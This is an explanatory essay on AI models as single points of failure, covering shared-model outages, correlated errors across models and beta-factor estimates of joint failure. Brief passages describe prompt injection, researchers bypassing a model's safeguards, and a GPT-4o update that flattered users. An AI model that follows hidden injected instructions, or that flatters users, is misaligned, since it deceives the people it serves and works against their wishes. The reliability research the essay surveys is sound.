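# Technical Standards for Reliable AI: Do They Reduce Single Points of Failure, and What Do They Cost?

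## What is a single point of failure in AI, and what has been proposed?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions, and companies build many different products on it. A handful of companies make the most capable models. Otherwise unrelated hospitals, banks and public offices may therefore depend on the same model, and if it stops working or starts giving bad answers, they are all affected at once. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure.

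One proposed remedy is to make each model less likely to fail, through technical standards, audits and reporting requirements. The main objection is that these are expensive and complicated. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes both the remedy and the objection in a single paragraph. Governments agreed to support the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and 96 experts contributed to it, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The report summarises research and recommends no particular policy, so "proposed" here means only that researchers have explored these measures and that they could reduce the risk.

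### Twelve hospitals and one model

Suppose that, of twelve hospitals in one region, some use a product that turns a doctor's dictation into notes, some use one that drafts discharge letters, and others use one that sorts incoming messages by urgency. The products come from different software firms and look nothing alike, but they all send their text to the same general-purpose model. The company that develops and supplies that model is the *provider*. Each hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses the model in its own work.

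Bengio defines a *single point of failure* as a part whose failure disrupts the entire system. For the region's hospitals, the model is such a part, and a purchasing department that checked only its list of suppliers would not find it. If the model fails, the hospitals lose their tools together. This is a *joint failure*, in which many users fail at the same time because they share a model or a fault. Engineers use a related term, *common-cause failure*, when several components fail from one shared cause, so that a spare does not help. For example, a hospital that keeps a second dictation product in reserve gains little if that product uses the same model. A working *fallback* is another model, another supplier or a manual process that can take over when the first one fails, such as staff who can type up the notes themselves.

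Two of the terms are numbers. The *failure rate* is how often a model fails, per task or per period, under stated conditions of use. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does what users require of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of tasks. Suppose the dictation product has a failure rate of one note with a garbled drug dose in every 10,000. If the errors are independent, a ward that dictates 500 notes a week has about a 95% chance of a week without one. The conditions matter because a rate measured in a quiet office may not hold in an emergency department at night. In the second edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. That works for ordinary discussion, but it gives the writer of a standard no number on which to set a limit.

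The other terms describe proposed remedies. A *technical standard* is an agreed document that sets requirements, test methods or procedures, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. European standards bodies write a *harmonised standard* at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and authorities presume that a product meeting it also meets the matching legal requirement. A *conformity assessment* is a check, by the provider or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. An *audit* is a systematic check of a model or its developer against stated criteria, by the developer's own staff or an outside party. A *reporting requirement* is a duty to tell an authority or the public about incidents, tests or risks.

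In the hospital case, a standard could specify how to test the dictation model and how many garbled doses are too many. If it were a harmonised standard, meeting it would also count as meeting the corresponding EU rule. A conformity assessment would check whether the model stays within that limit, and an auditor might review the provider's records of how it tests updates. Under a reporting requirement, the provider would have to tell the health authority that last month's update had caused the model to start omitting doses.

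### Five ways a model can fail its users

A hospital's AI model can fail in different ways, and a measure that helps with one kind of failure may do nothing for another.

- The model is unavailable. The provider's servers go down, and dictation, letters and message sorting all stop on the same morning. At least everyone notices.
- The model gets worse and nobody notices. A provider may change a model to improve one quality and damage another. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, unsafe medical advice among them, while their scores on standard tests stayed similar.
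- The model gives wrong answers. Lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a model had made up, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Fabrications of this sort, which researchers call hallucinations, have generally become rarer since January 2025, though systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks.
- The model has a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or database that the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. An attack that works through one hospital's product may work through the others.
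- The provider withdraws the model, or a regulator orders it off the market. It may have worked perfectly until the last day. A repair can have a milder form of the same effect, because fixing a model that is already in use disrupts the work of those who rely on it.

Research on AI reliability covers this list unevenly. Bengio and colleagues categorize reliability failures as hallucinations, basic reasoning failures, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and breakdowns between AI systems working together. They treat deliberate attacks separately. Their categories do not include outages or withdrawals, although for a hospital these are the most obvious ways to lose twelve sites at once. Testing a model's accuracy does not show whether its servers will stay up or whether the provider will still sell it next year.

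### Why so many users depend on so few models

The main reason is the cost of entry. Estimated training costs rose from $930 for the original Transformer in 2017, the design behind today's language models, to about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, who put the growth since 2020 at about 3.5 times a year. A provider pays for training once and each further query costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Those customers also generate data that the firm can use to train its next model. Established technology companies also have large proprietary datasets and the money to hire scarce researchers. A newcomer that rents computers instead of buying them still depends on the large firms, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67% of the cloud computing market, according to 2024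 figures. Small firms that do well tend to be bought, which makes public support for competitors less effective than it sounds.

### The proposal of January 2025

The interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), from May 2024, already had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. By January 2025, Bengio was concerned that many applications in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity had come to rely on the dominant models, and these sectors also depend on each other. A bug, a security hole or a built-in bias in one such model could then cause failures in several industries at once. His example is a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attacks. Others have proposed this scenario, and he does not present it as something that has happened.

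Bengio's paragraph on remedies discusses technical standards "to identify and mitigate single points of failure", and then the separate aim of making individual models less likely to fail or be unsafe. A standard for identifying single points of failure might require hospitals' suppliers to declare which model their products run on, so that someone could count the hospitals relying on each model. This would not change the model itself. A standard for making the model fail less often would set tests for its provider, but the hospitals might still not know that they depend on the same model. Bengio's stated reasoning concerns the lower failure rate. He names technical standards, auditing and reporting requirements as examples of what researchers have explored, and adds that these involve "significant costs and complexity". He gives no figure for the costs and does not say who would bear them.

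The cited support is thin. The only reference for technical standards is a 2024 book chapter by Trivedi, Aggarwal and Rastogi, "Enhancing the Power of Cyber-Physical Systems Enabled with AI". Cyber-physical systems are physical machinery under software control, such as power grids and factory robots, and they differ considerably from a language model that drafts discharge letters. A chapter by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini on credible third-party audits is cited for both auditing and reporting, so reporting requirements have no reference of their own. The reference for costs is a study by Stein and colleagues on whether public or private bodies should run evaluations and audits of advanced AI. None of the three titles mentions single points of failure or shared models. The proposal may still be right, and a survey of the whole field cannot argue every point at length. But a reader who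 wants to know whether standards reduce joint failures, or what they would cost, needs better evidence than these titles suggest.

Bengio finds little work on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI. He also finds no established method for modelling their impact, because it is hard to predict how a failure spreads through institutions that depend on each other. Methods for measuring the reliability of AI systems exist, but they are few and not widely adopted. He concludes that safeguards may be incomplete or ineffective because policymakers and developers lack good data on where the weak points are. Without a model of the damage, neither supporters nor critics of the proposal can show how much a lower failure rate would help or whether that benefit would justify the costs.

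### What the February 2026 edition adds

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and market concentration no longer has its own section. Single points of failure are now covered among the institutional challenges that make AI hard to govern. The passage is short and proposes no remedy, but it explains more fully than the first edition did how users come to share a fault.

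A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications that reach billions of people, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Buying from a different provider may not avoid the problem, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may therefore have the same weaknesses. If so, the second dictation product could fail on the same notes as the first even though it runs on another company's model. Studies of correlated errors examine how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may fail together if they use the same underlying model or the same tools, but that evidence of this from deployed systems remains limited.

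They also point out that providers and regulators struggle to see all the applications that run on a model. That makes thorough testing before release very difficult. For example, a provider that doesn't know the twelve hospitals use its model will not have tested its update on their notes.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that evidence of risk management's real-world effectiveness "remains limited", partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge it. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, so an outage that stops dictation across a region falls outside their main focus. The frameworks also typically set no numerical limits on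 risk, whereas aviation and nuclear power do.

Standards and third-party audits do appear again in the chapter on societal resilience, alongside designs that preserve people's ability to maintain critical functions when an AI system fails. The chapter's examples come from risks that did not involve AI, and Bengio and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

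They also report that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies have put them to much wider commercial use as a result. Failures may therefore have become less frequent while each one affects more organisations at once. Any judgement of the proposal has to consider separately how often a model fails and how many users each failure affects. If the hospitals' model fails half as often, for example, they have half as many outages, but each outage still affects all twelve. Standards and audits of the model mainly reduce how often it fails, while fallbacks and a wider spread of suppliers reduce the number of users affected, provided that the alternatives do not share the fault.

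## How does a fault in one model reach many users at once?

When a doctor in one of the twelve hospitals dictates a note, the dictation product sends the words over the internet to the provider's programming interface, or API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The provider checks the customer's account, picks a server, runs the model there and returns the answer. A fault at any of these points can prevent the note from being completed, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

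On the evening of 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI disrupted several products for about two and a quarter hours. OpenAI (2026) explains that a configuration change made an internal service keep opening connections to a component that several products share, which used up capacity. Companies building on the API waited longer for answers, programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were wrongly told that they had sent too many requests, and some ChatGPT users could not log in. Because the symptoms differed, customers would have had little reason to suspect a single cause.

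One wrong setting in a shared system can cause failures for many users at once. On 24 June 2025 a routing rule sent API traffic to the wrong servers, and most requests to the affected address failed for 13 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025). Service returned as soon as engineers removed the rule. A repair to a shared system reaches users as fast as a fault does, which is an advantage over twelve hospitals each fixing their own software.

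### An outage of fifteen hours

On the night of 9 June 2025, a scheduled update restarted the network software on many of OpenAI's servers. The restart clashed with another program and deleted the servers' routes to the network, so they could no longer receive work. OpenAI reports that errors peaked at about 35% of requests in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers and had to reinstall them in bulk. Full service returned 15 hours and 24 minutes after the first alert.

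A 25% error rate can cause more than 25% of a product's jobs to fail. If each job needs four successful requests, and requests fail at random and are not retried, the product finishes only about 32% of its jobs.

Two companies whose products rely on OpenAI posted notices that day. *Reported Third Party Event* (2025), from the status-page tracker Pingoru, records that Kustomer, which sells customer-service software, warned of errors in its AI agents, its summaries and two assistants. Kustomer posted its notice nearly eight hours after OpenAI's servers began to fail. Prepr, which customers use to manage website content, also had trouble with its AI features, and Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) puts the incident at 19 hours and 51 minutes. Prepr closed it about ten hours after OpenAI had finished its repairs, which may just reflect office hours. A shop that rents its chatbot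 from Kustomer is one step further from the fault, and may not have known that it depended on OpenAI at all.

### A loss of quality that the tests missed

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced this to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model, 0.8% at first, to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic made the problem much worse, and the share reached a peak of 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users kept getting bad answers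 while others noticed nothing.

The second bug began on 25 August and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed the change that caused it on 2 September.

The remaining bug affected how the model chooses words. A model writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is and then drawing one of the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that on one type of chip the most probable word was occasionally left out of the draw, because steps of the calculation that used different numerical precision could rank different words first. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

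Anthropic runs standard tests and tries changes on small groups of users first. Neither caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last cloud platform that resells Claude on 18 September, more than six weeks after the first bug appeared.

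The failure rate also depended on where a customer bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic says the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. A laboratory test of Sonnet 4 in July could not have found these faults, because the model had not changed. Anthropic also says it doesn't usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure, so smaller losses of quality may never become public.

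Providers sometimes have to reverse a model update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began restoring the earlier version three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

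### A model withdrawn for eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, received his last answer just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. His next query returned an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

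The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day as the order, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argued that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a commercial model. The company later tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same flaws, a conclusion that was clearly in its interest.

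The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model came back with a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. A software firm that had built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days therefore got back a slightly different model. Few firms can have built much in three days, but the same order against a two-year-old model would have done far more damage.

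A common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses might have kept Fable 5 on the market, though a limit on garbled doses would not have. Anthropic is drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how much an attacker gains, across how many tasks, how easily the bypass can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A government could then at least check a report against an agreed scale before acting.

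### Does switching to another model help?

During the June 2026 fault, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed up, so switching to another Claude model would have worked. At other times, several Claude models have failed together. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates across multiple models* (2026) describes a fault on 18 February 2026 that affected the Claude app, the API and Claude Code for nearly three hours. The outage tracker IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists 78 minutes of errors across at least five Claude models. A hospital that kept a second Claude model in reserve could have lost both in such an outage.

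Having a second AI provider is usually safer, but several providers can fail at once. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, all had trouble. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) notes that Microsoft's cloud service was also failing and that people were speculating about a connection. Neither RTTNews nor Republic World's *Global AI Blackout* gives a confirmed common cause. At one point, the tracking site Downdetector had over 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT, about 1,400 about Claude and 1,200 about Grok, so these may have been three faults of quite different size. The timing may have been a coincidence, or the providers may share a cloud supplier. A hospital can't tell from its contracts with two AI providers whether they rent servers from the same company.

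A backup system helps with wrong answers only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were unrelated. Suppose two systems for screening job applications each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were unrelated, both would wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants. If they both wrongly reject the same 5% instead, the ratio is 5.

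The ratio can mislead because it can rise while fewer people are harmed. It is 10 for two identical systems with a 10% failure rate and 100 for two identical systems with a 1% failure rate, although the second pair fails a tenth as many people.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to share more failures. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably had that effect, but sharing an underlying model did so only sometimes. Much depended on how developers adapted the model. Products failed the same people more consistently when developers trained only a simple layer on top of the unchanged model than when they retrained the whole model. These experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are small and old by today's standards, so they are better evidence that adaptation matters than of how much failures overlap in today's products.

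*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same provider or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, after correcting for how often accurate models agree because both are right.

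The 60% figure is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong, not the chance that the second model is wrong whenever the first one is. It matters most to a hospital that runs two models side by side and has staff check any disagreement. If the figure held for dictation, that check would miss 60% of the cases where both models are wrong. More capable models also make fewer errors, so the number of these cases can fall even as the models agree in a larger share of them.

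The overlap may arise partly because developers train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied how this affects security. They count how many different malicious inputs an attacker would need to make a given share of a group of models fail, then divide by the size of the group. If the attacker's target is 17 out of 20 models, the score is 0.05 when one input defeats all 17 and 0.85 when each needs its own.

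In a controlled experiment, the researchers took 20 simple programs of varied design that recognise handwritten digits and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" program. An attacker then needed clearly fewer different inputs to defeat 85% of the group. The success rate of attacks on each program separately hardly changed, so tests of one program at a time would have missed the effect. In groups of open language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude Opus model, the estimated score was also lower than in the corresponding groups of parent models. The method assumes an attacker with full access to the models' inner workings. Outsiders don't have that access to commercial models such as Claude, so the result does not apply directly to a hospital renting from two large providers. It is more relevant to a hospital that keeps an open model from a third developer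 as its fallback, because that model may have been trained on the outputs of the one it is supposed to replace.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze mathematically how far developers could avoid shared errors in models that sort cases into two classes. Training again on the same data can produce a model that fails on different cases if the errors come from chance in the training process, but not if they come from a gap in the data. For example, if a type of patient makes up one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no such patient, and every model trained on that sample may then fail that patient. With 5,000 cases, the chance of a gap falls to about 0.7%. In the worst case, then, only more data helps. Developers of today's language models draw on overlapping text from the internet, so gaps in that text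 seem a plausible explanation for some of what Kim and colleagues measured, though Cohen and colleagues prove theorems and did not test any language models.

### Can a better shared model leave everyone worse off?

In theory, a fault in one model can reach many users at once when they all rely on that model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two hypothetical firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

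Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates, and only the best one is worth anything to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. If each firm uses its own human evaluator, one of them gets the best candidate in 88.4% of cases. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 87.7%, because when the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms make the same mistake. But if only one firm went back to its human evaluator, its own chance of getting the best candidate would drop from 43.9% to 43.0%, so neither firm gains by switching back on its own.

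The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm does better with its own evaluator, whose independent ranking may identify a good candidate the algorithm missed. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, a firm using a human evaluator would do better if its rival also used one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if both used human evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm is then made very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although together they are still worse off than if both used human evaluators.

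Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, a firm must be left with better candidates when its rival is less accurate. The proof shows that such a trap exists, but not that it is large or common. In the example above, the trap exists only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 59% to 62% of the time. Below that range at least one firm keeps its evaluator, and above it both firms are better off with the shared algorithm.

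Raghavan has since argued that critics make too much of monoculture, the use of one algorithm by everybody. Their most common complaint is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. They add that a candidate rejected by the first firm can still get a job, because the runner-up there may be the second firm's top choice among those left.

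Hedden and Raghavan find that sharing one algorithm can raise or lower the risk of shutting out a whole group, such as people of one race, depending on what one assumes about the rankings. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a single shared algorithm is certain to exclude one group, while a mixture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, the shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can, through an unlucky combination of rankings. If the rankings are random, the risk is the same either way. Hedden and Raghavan partly accept another objection, that several different algorithms together hold more information than a single one that is no better than each of them, and give unfamiliar types of candidate more of a chance. Combining them all into one large algorithm could recover that advantage, but they are unsure whether this is feasible in practice.

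Their defence works for hiring because the number of jobs is fixed, so one person's loss is another's gain. But a medical error in one hospital doesn't spare a patient in another, and if the shared model garbles a dose, twelve hospitals can all make the error on the same day. Kleinberg and Raghavan's trap also has little bearing on the hospitals, because they don't compete with each other for notes. However, Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. That does apply to the hospitals, and it is a good argument for concentrating tests and audits on the few models that everyone uses.

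### From shared errors on tests to joint failure across sectors

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on exam questions, CVs and images. Incident reports show that products on the same provider's servers lose service together. It is still an inference that one wrong answer could harm hospitals, banks and public offices at the same time. For that to happen, the models would have to share errors on the inputs these organisations send, the products would have to fail to catch them, and staff would have to act on them. The errors would also have to happen close enough together that the organisations could not help each other. Each step is plausible, but none of the studies above tested the whole sequence.

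AI agents could shorten it, since they act with less human checking. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They describe how an organisation can check its own agents for this, but don't assess how severe the consequences would be. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

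Even for outages, where joint failure is well documented, the providers' reports leave out the figures that matter most here, which are how many organisations depended on the affected requests and how many of them had a fallback. OpenAI gives the share of requests that failed, and Anthropic gives the share that went to the wrong server. An error rate of 25% could mean that every customer lost a quarter of its requests or that a quarter of customers lost all of them. In a region where twelve hospitals use the model, the first case would disrupt all twelve, while the second might cut off three completely and leave the rest unaffected.

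## How much does a lower failure rate reduce the risk of joint failure?

This example uses invented figures because there are no published ones to work from. Suppose that 100 hospitals share one model, and that each year the model has a 2% chance of a serious failure, meaning one that leaves every hospital without a safe product for a day. That gives an average of two hospital failures a year (100 × 0.02), but the failures happen together. On average, all 100 hospitals fail in two years out of 100, and none fail in the other 98.

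If the hospitals used 100 unrelated models instead, each failing in 2% of years, the average number of failures per year would be the same, but they would be spread over more years. At least one model would fail in about 87% of years, and ten or more would fail in the same year about once every 29,000 years.

Suppose a standard halves the shared model's failure rate. The average falls to one hospital failure a year, and the chance that all the hospitals fail falls to 1%. Over a long period this is a large benefit, although each failure still affects all 100 hospitals at once. That matters if the harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected. It probably does, because a hospital without dictation can borrow typists from its neighbours only when their dictation still works.

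### A second model in reserve

Suppose instead that nobody improves the model, but every hospital gets the same second model from another provider as a fallback. It also fails in about 2% of years. If the two models failed independently, both would fail in 0.04% of years (0.02 × 0.02). But suppose half of each model's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as an outage at a cloud company that rents servers to both providers. Each model then has a 1% chance a year of failing from the shared cause and a 1% chance of failing from a fault of its own.

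The hospitals lose both models in the 1% of years when the shared cause occurs. They also lose both if it doesn't occur but each model has its own fault, which adds about 0.01% (0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01). The total is 1.01%, roughly what the standard achieved.

This calculation treats any two failures in the same year as overlapping. For a common-cause failure, Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* requires the items to fail "within a specified time", and a year is too long for a hospital. If each fault lasts one day and starts on a random date, two faults in the same year overlap only about once in 180 cases. That lowers the 0.01% further but doesn't change the shared 1%. The simplification is more accurate for a fallback that nobody tests, because it can break in January and stay broken until someone needs it in November.

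A standard could also cut each model's failure rate from 2% to 1%. How much that helps depends on which faults it removes. If it removes only each model's own faults, the hospitals still lose both models in 1% of years, hardly less often than before. Removing only the shared faults instead would lower that to about 0.01% of years. An assessor who tested one model at a time would measure the same improvement in both cases.

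Requiring each provider to test its own updates would mostly remove faults specific to that provider. To reduce faults that providers share, a standard might require them to disclose which cloud companies they rent from, or to test their models on cases that other providers' models got wrong.

The region could also split its hospitals between the two models, with 50 on each and no fallback. The average would stay at about two hospital failures a year. All 100 would fail in 1.01% of years, and 50 would fail in about another 2%. Unlike a working fallback, which prevents some failures, splitting the hospitals only makes some failures smaller.

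### What if a certificate attracts more users?

Suppose a standard halves the failure rate of a single shared model, and the certificate then persuades another 100 hospitals to adopt it. The expected number of hospital failures returns to two a year (200 × 0.01), and each failure of the model affects twice as many hospitals.

Whether this is a bad outcome depends on what the new hospitals used before. If they used other models that each failed in 2% of years, the 200 hospitals have gone from an average of four failures a year to two. If they used typists, the certificate has exposed them to a failure they didn't face before.

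Harm may also grow faster than the number of hospitals that fail together. If it grows with the square of that number, halving the failure rate while doubling the number of hospitals that use the system doubles the expected harm. The number of hospitals using it can then grow by only about 41% before the standard's benefit is gone.

A certificate might also persuade hospitals to give up their fallback. Suppose a standard halves both the shared faults and the models' own faults, so that hospitals with a fallback lose service in about 0.5% of years. If they then cancel the fallback, the figure rises to 1%, barely below the 1.01% they had before the standard.

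Such a loss can happen gradually. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a financial firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed contact centre as its fallback. Because the assistant works well, the firm is tempted to cut staff until those left could no longer handle all the calls. Bengio and colleagues link better reliability to wider commercial use of AI, but they were describing better models, and it is unclear how much a certificate would add.

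### The beta-factor formula

Safety engineers use the letter β (beta) for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If *p* is the chance that one model fails in a year, the chance that both the model and its fallback fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of the shared cause, and ((1 − β)p)² is the chance that each model has a fault of its own. In the hospital example, p is 2% and β is 50%, so the two terms are 1% and 0.01%.

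PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, describes a simpler version that ignores multiple independent failures and assumes that a common cause always disables every component. The second assumption is pessimistic, because a faulty cloud region might stop one provider and only slow the other.

The table shows the chance that both models fail in a year, before and after a standard that halves all of their faults.

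| Share of failures from a common cause (β) | Each model fails in 2% of years | Each model fails in 1% of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1.01% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 2% | 1% |

Halving each model's failure rate cuts joint failures to a quarter if the models share no faults, but only to about half if they share many. When each model fails in 2% of years, shared faults cause most joint failures once β, the fraction of each model's failures they cause, is above about 2%. For models that fail in 0.1% of years, the threshold is about 0.1%. So as models become more reliable, even a small β is enough for shared faults to cause most of the remaining joint failures.

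A working fallback leaves a fraction of about β of the original risk, while a standard that halves the failure rate leaves half of it. The fallback therefore reduces the risk more if β is below about 50%. In the hospital example, adding a third model would reduce the risk very little further, because the shared cause would disable that model too.

β is difficult to estimate. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety Critical Railway Systems* describes the beta-factor model as the most widely used approach in industries such as nuclear power and railways. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, engineers estimate β by scoring a checklist of questions about a system's design and operation. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems, where operating data on shared failures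 are scarce.

General-purpose models have no agreed value of β, and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured can't stand in for one.

Assuming that β is zero because nobody has measured it would be a serious mistake. In the hospital example, it would put the risk at 0.04% instead of 1.01%, about 25 times too low. Zio (2025) warns of the same kind of "gross underestimation" in *Dependent failures*, a lecture on nuclear and industrial safety. He explains that modern technical systems have many spare components but still fail because one event can defeat several of them together, and his examples include the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant.

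### An experiment with 27 programs

A physical part can wear out while its spare still works, but software doesn't wear out, and a copy of a faulty program has the same fault. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, and all the versions run side by side and take a majority vote. This works as well as its supporters hoped only if the versions fail independently.

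Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

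Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. Joint failures actually occurred in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

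Using separate programs still greatly reduced failures. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, a program failed in about 702 of the million tests on average, and a pair of programs failed together in about 13. When one program failed, a randomly chosen second program also failed in only about 2% of cases, so having a second program available cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 1,900.

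The formula's β was about 2% for short programs that students wrote in the 1980s. That figure is not an estimate of β for language models trained on overlapping text.

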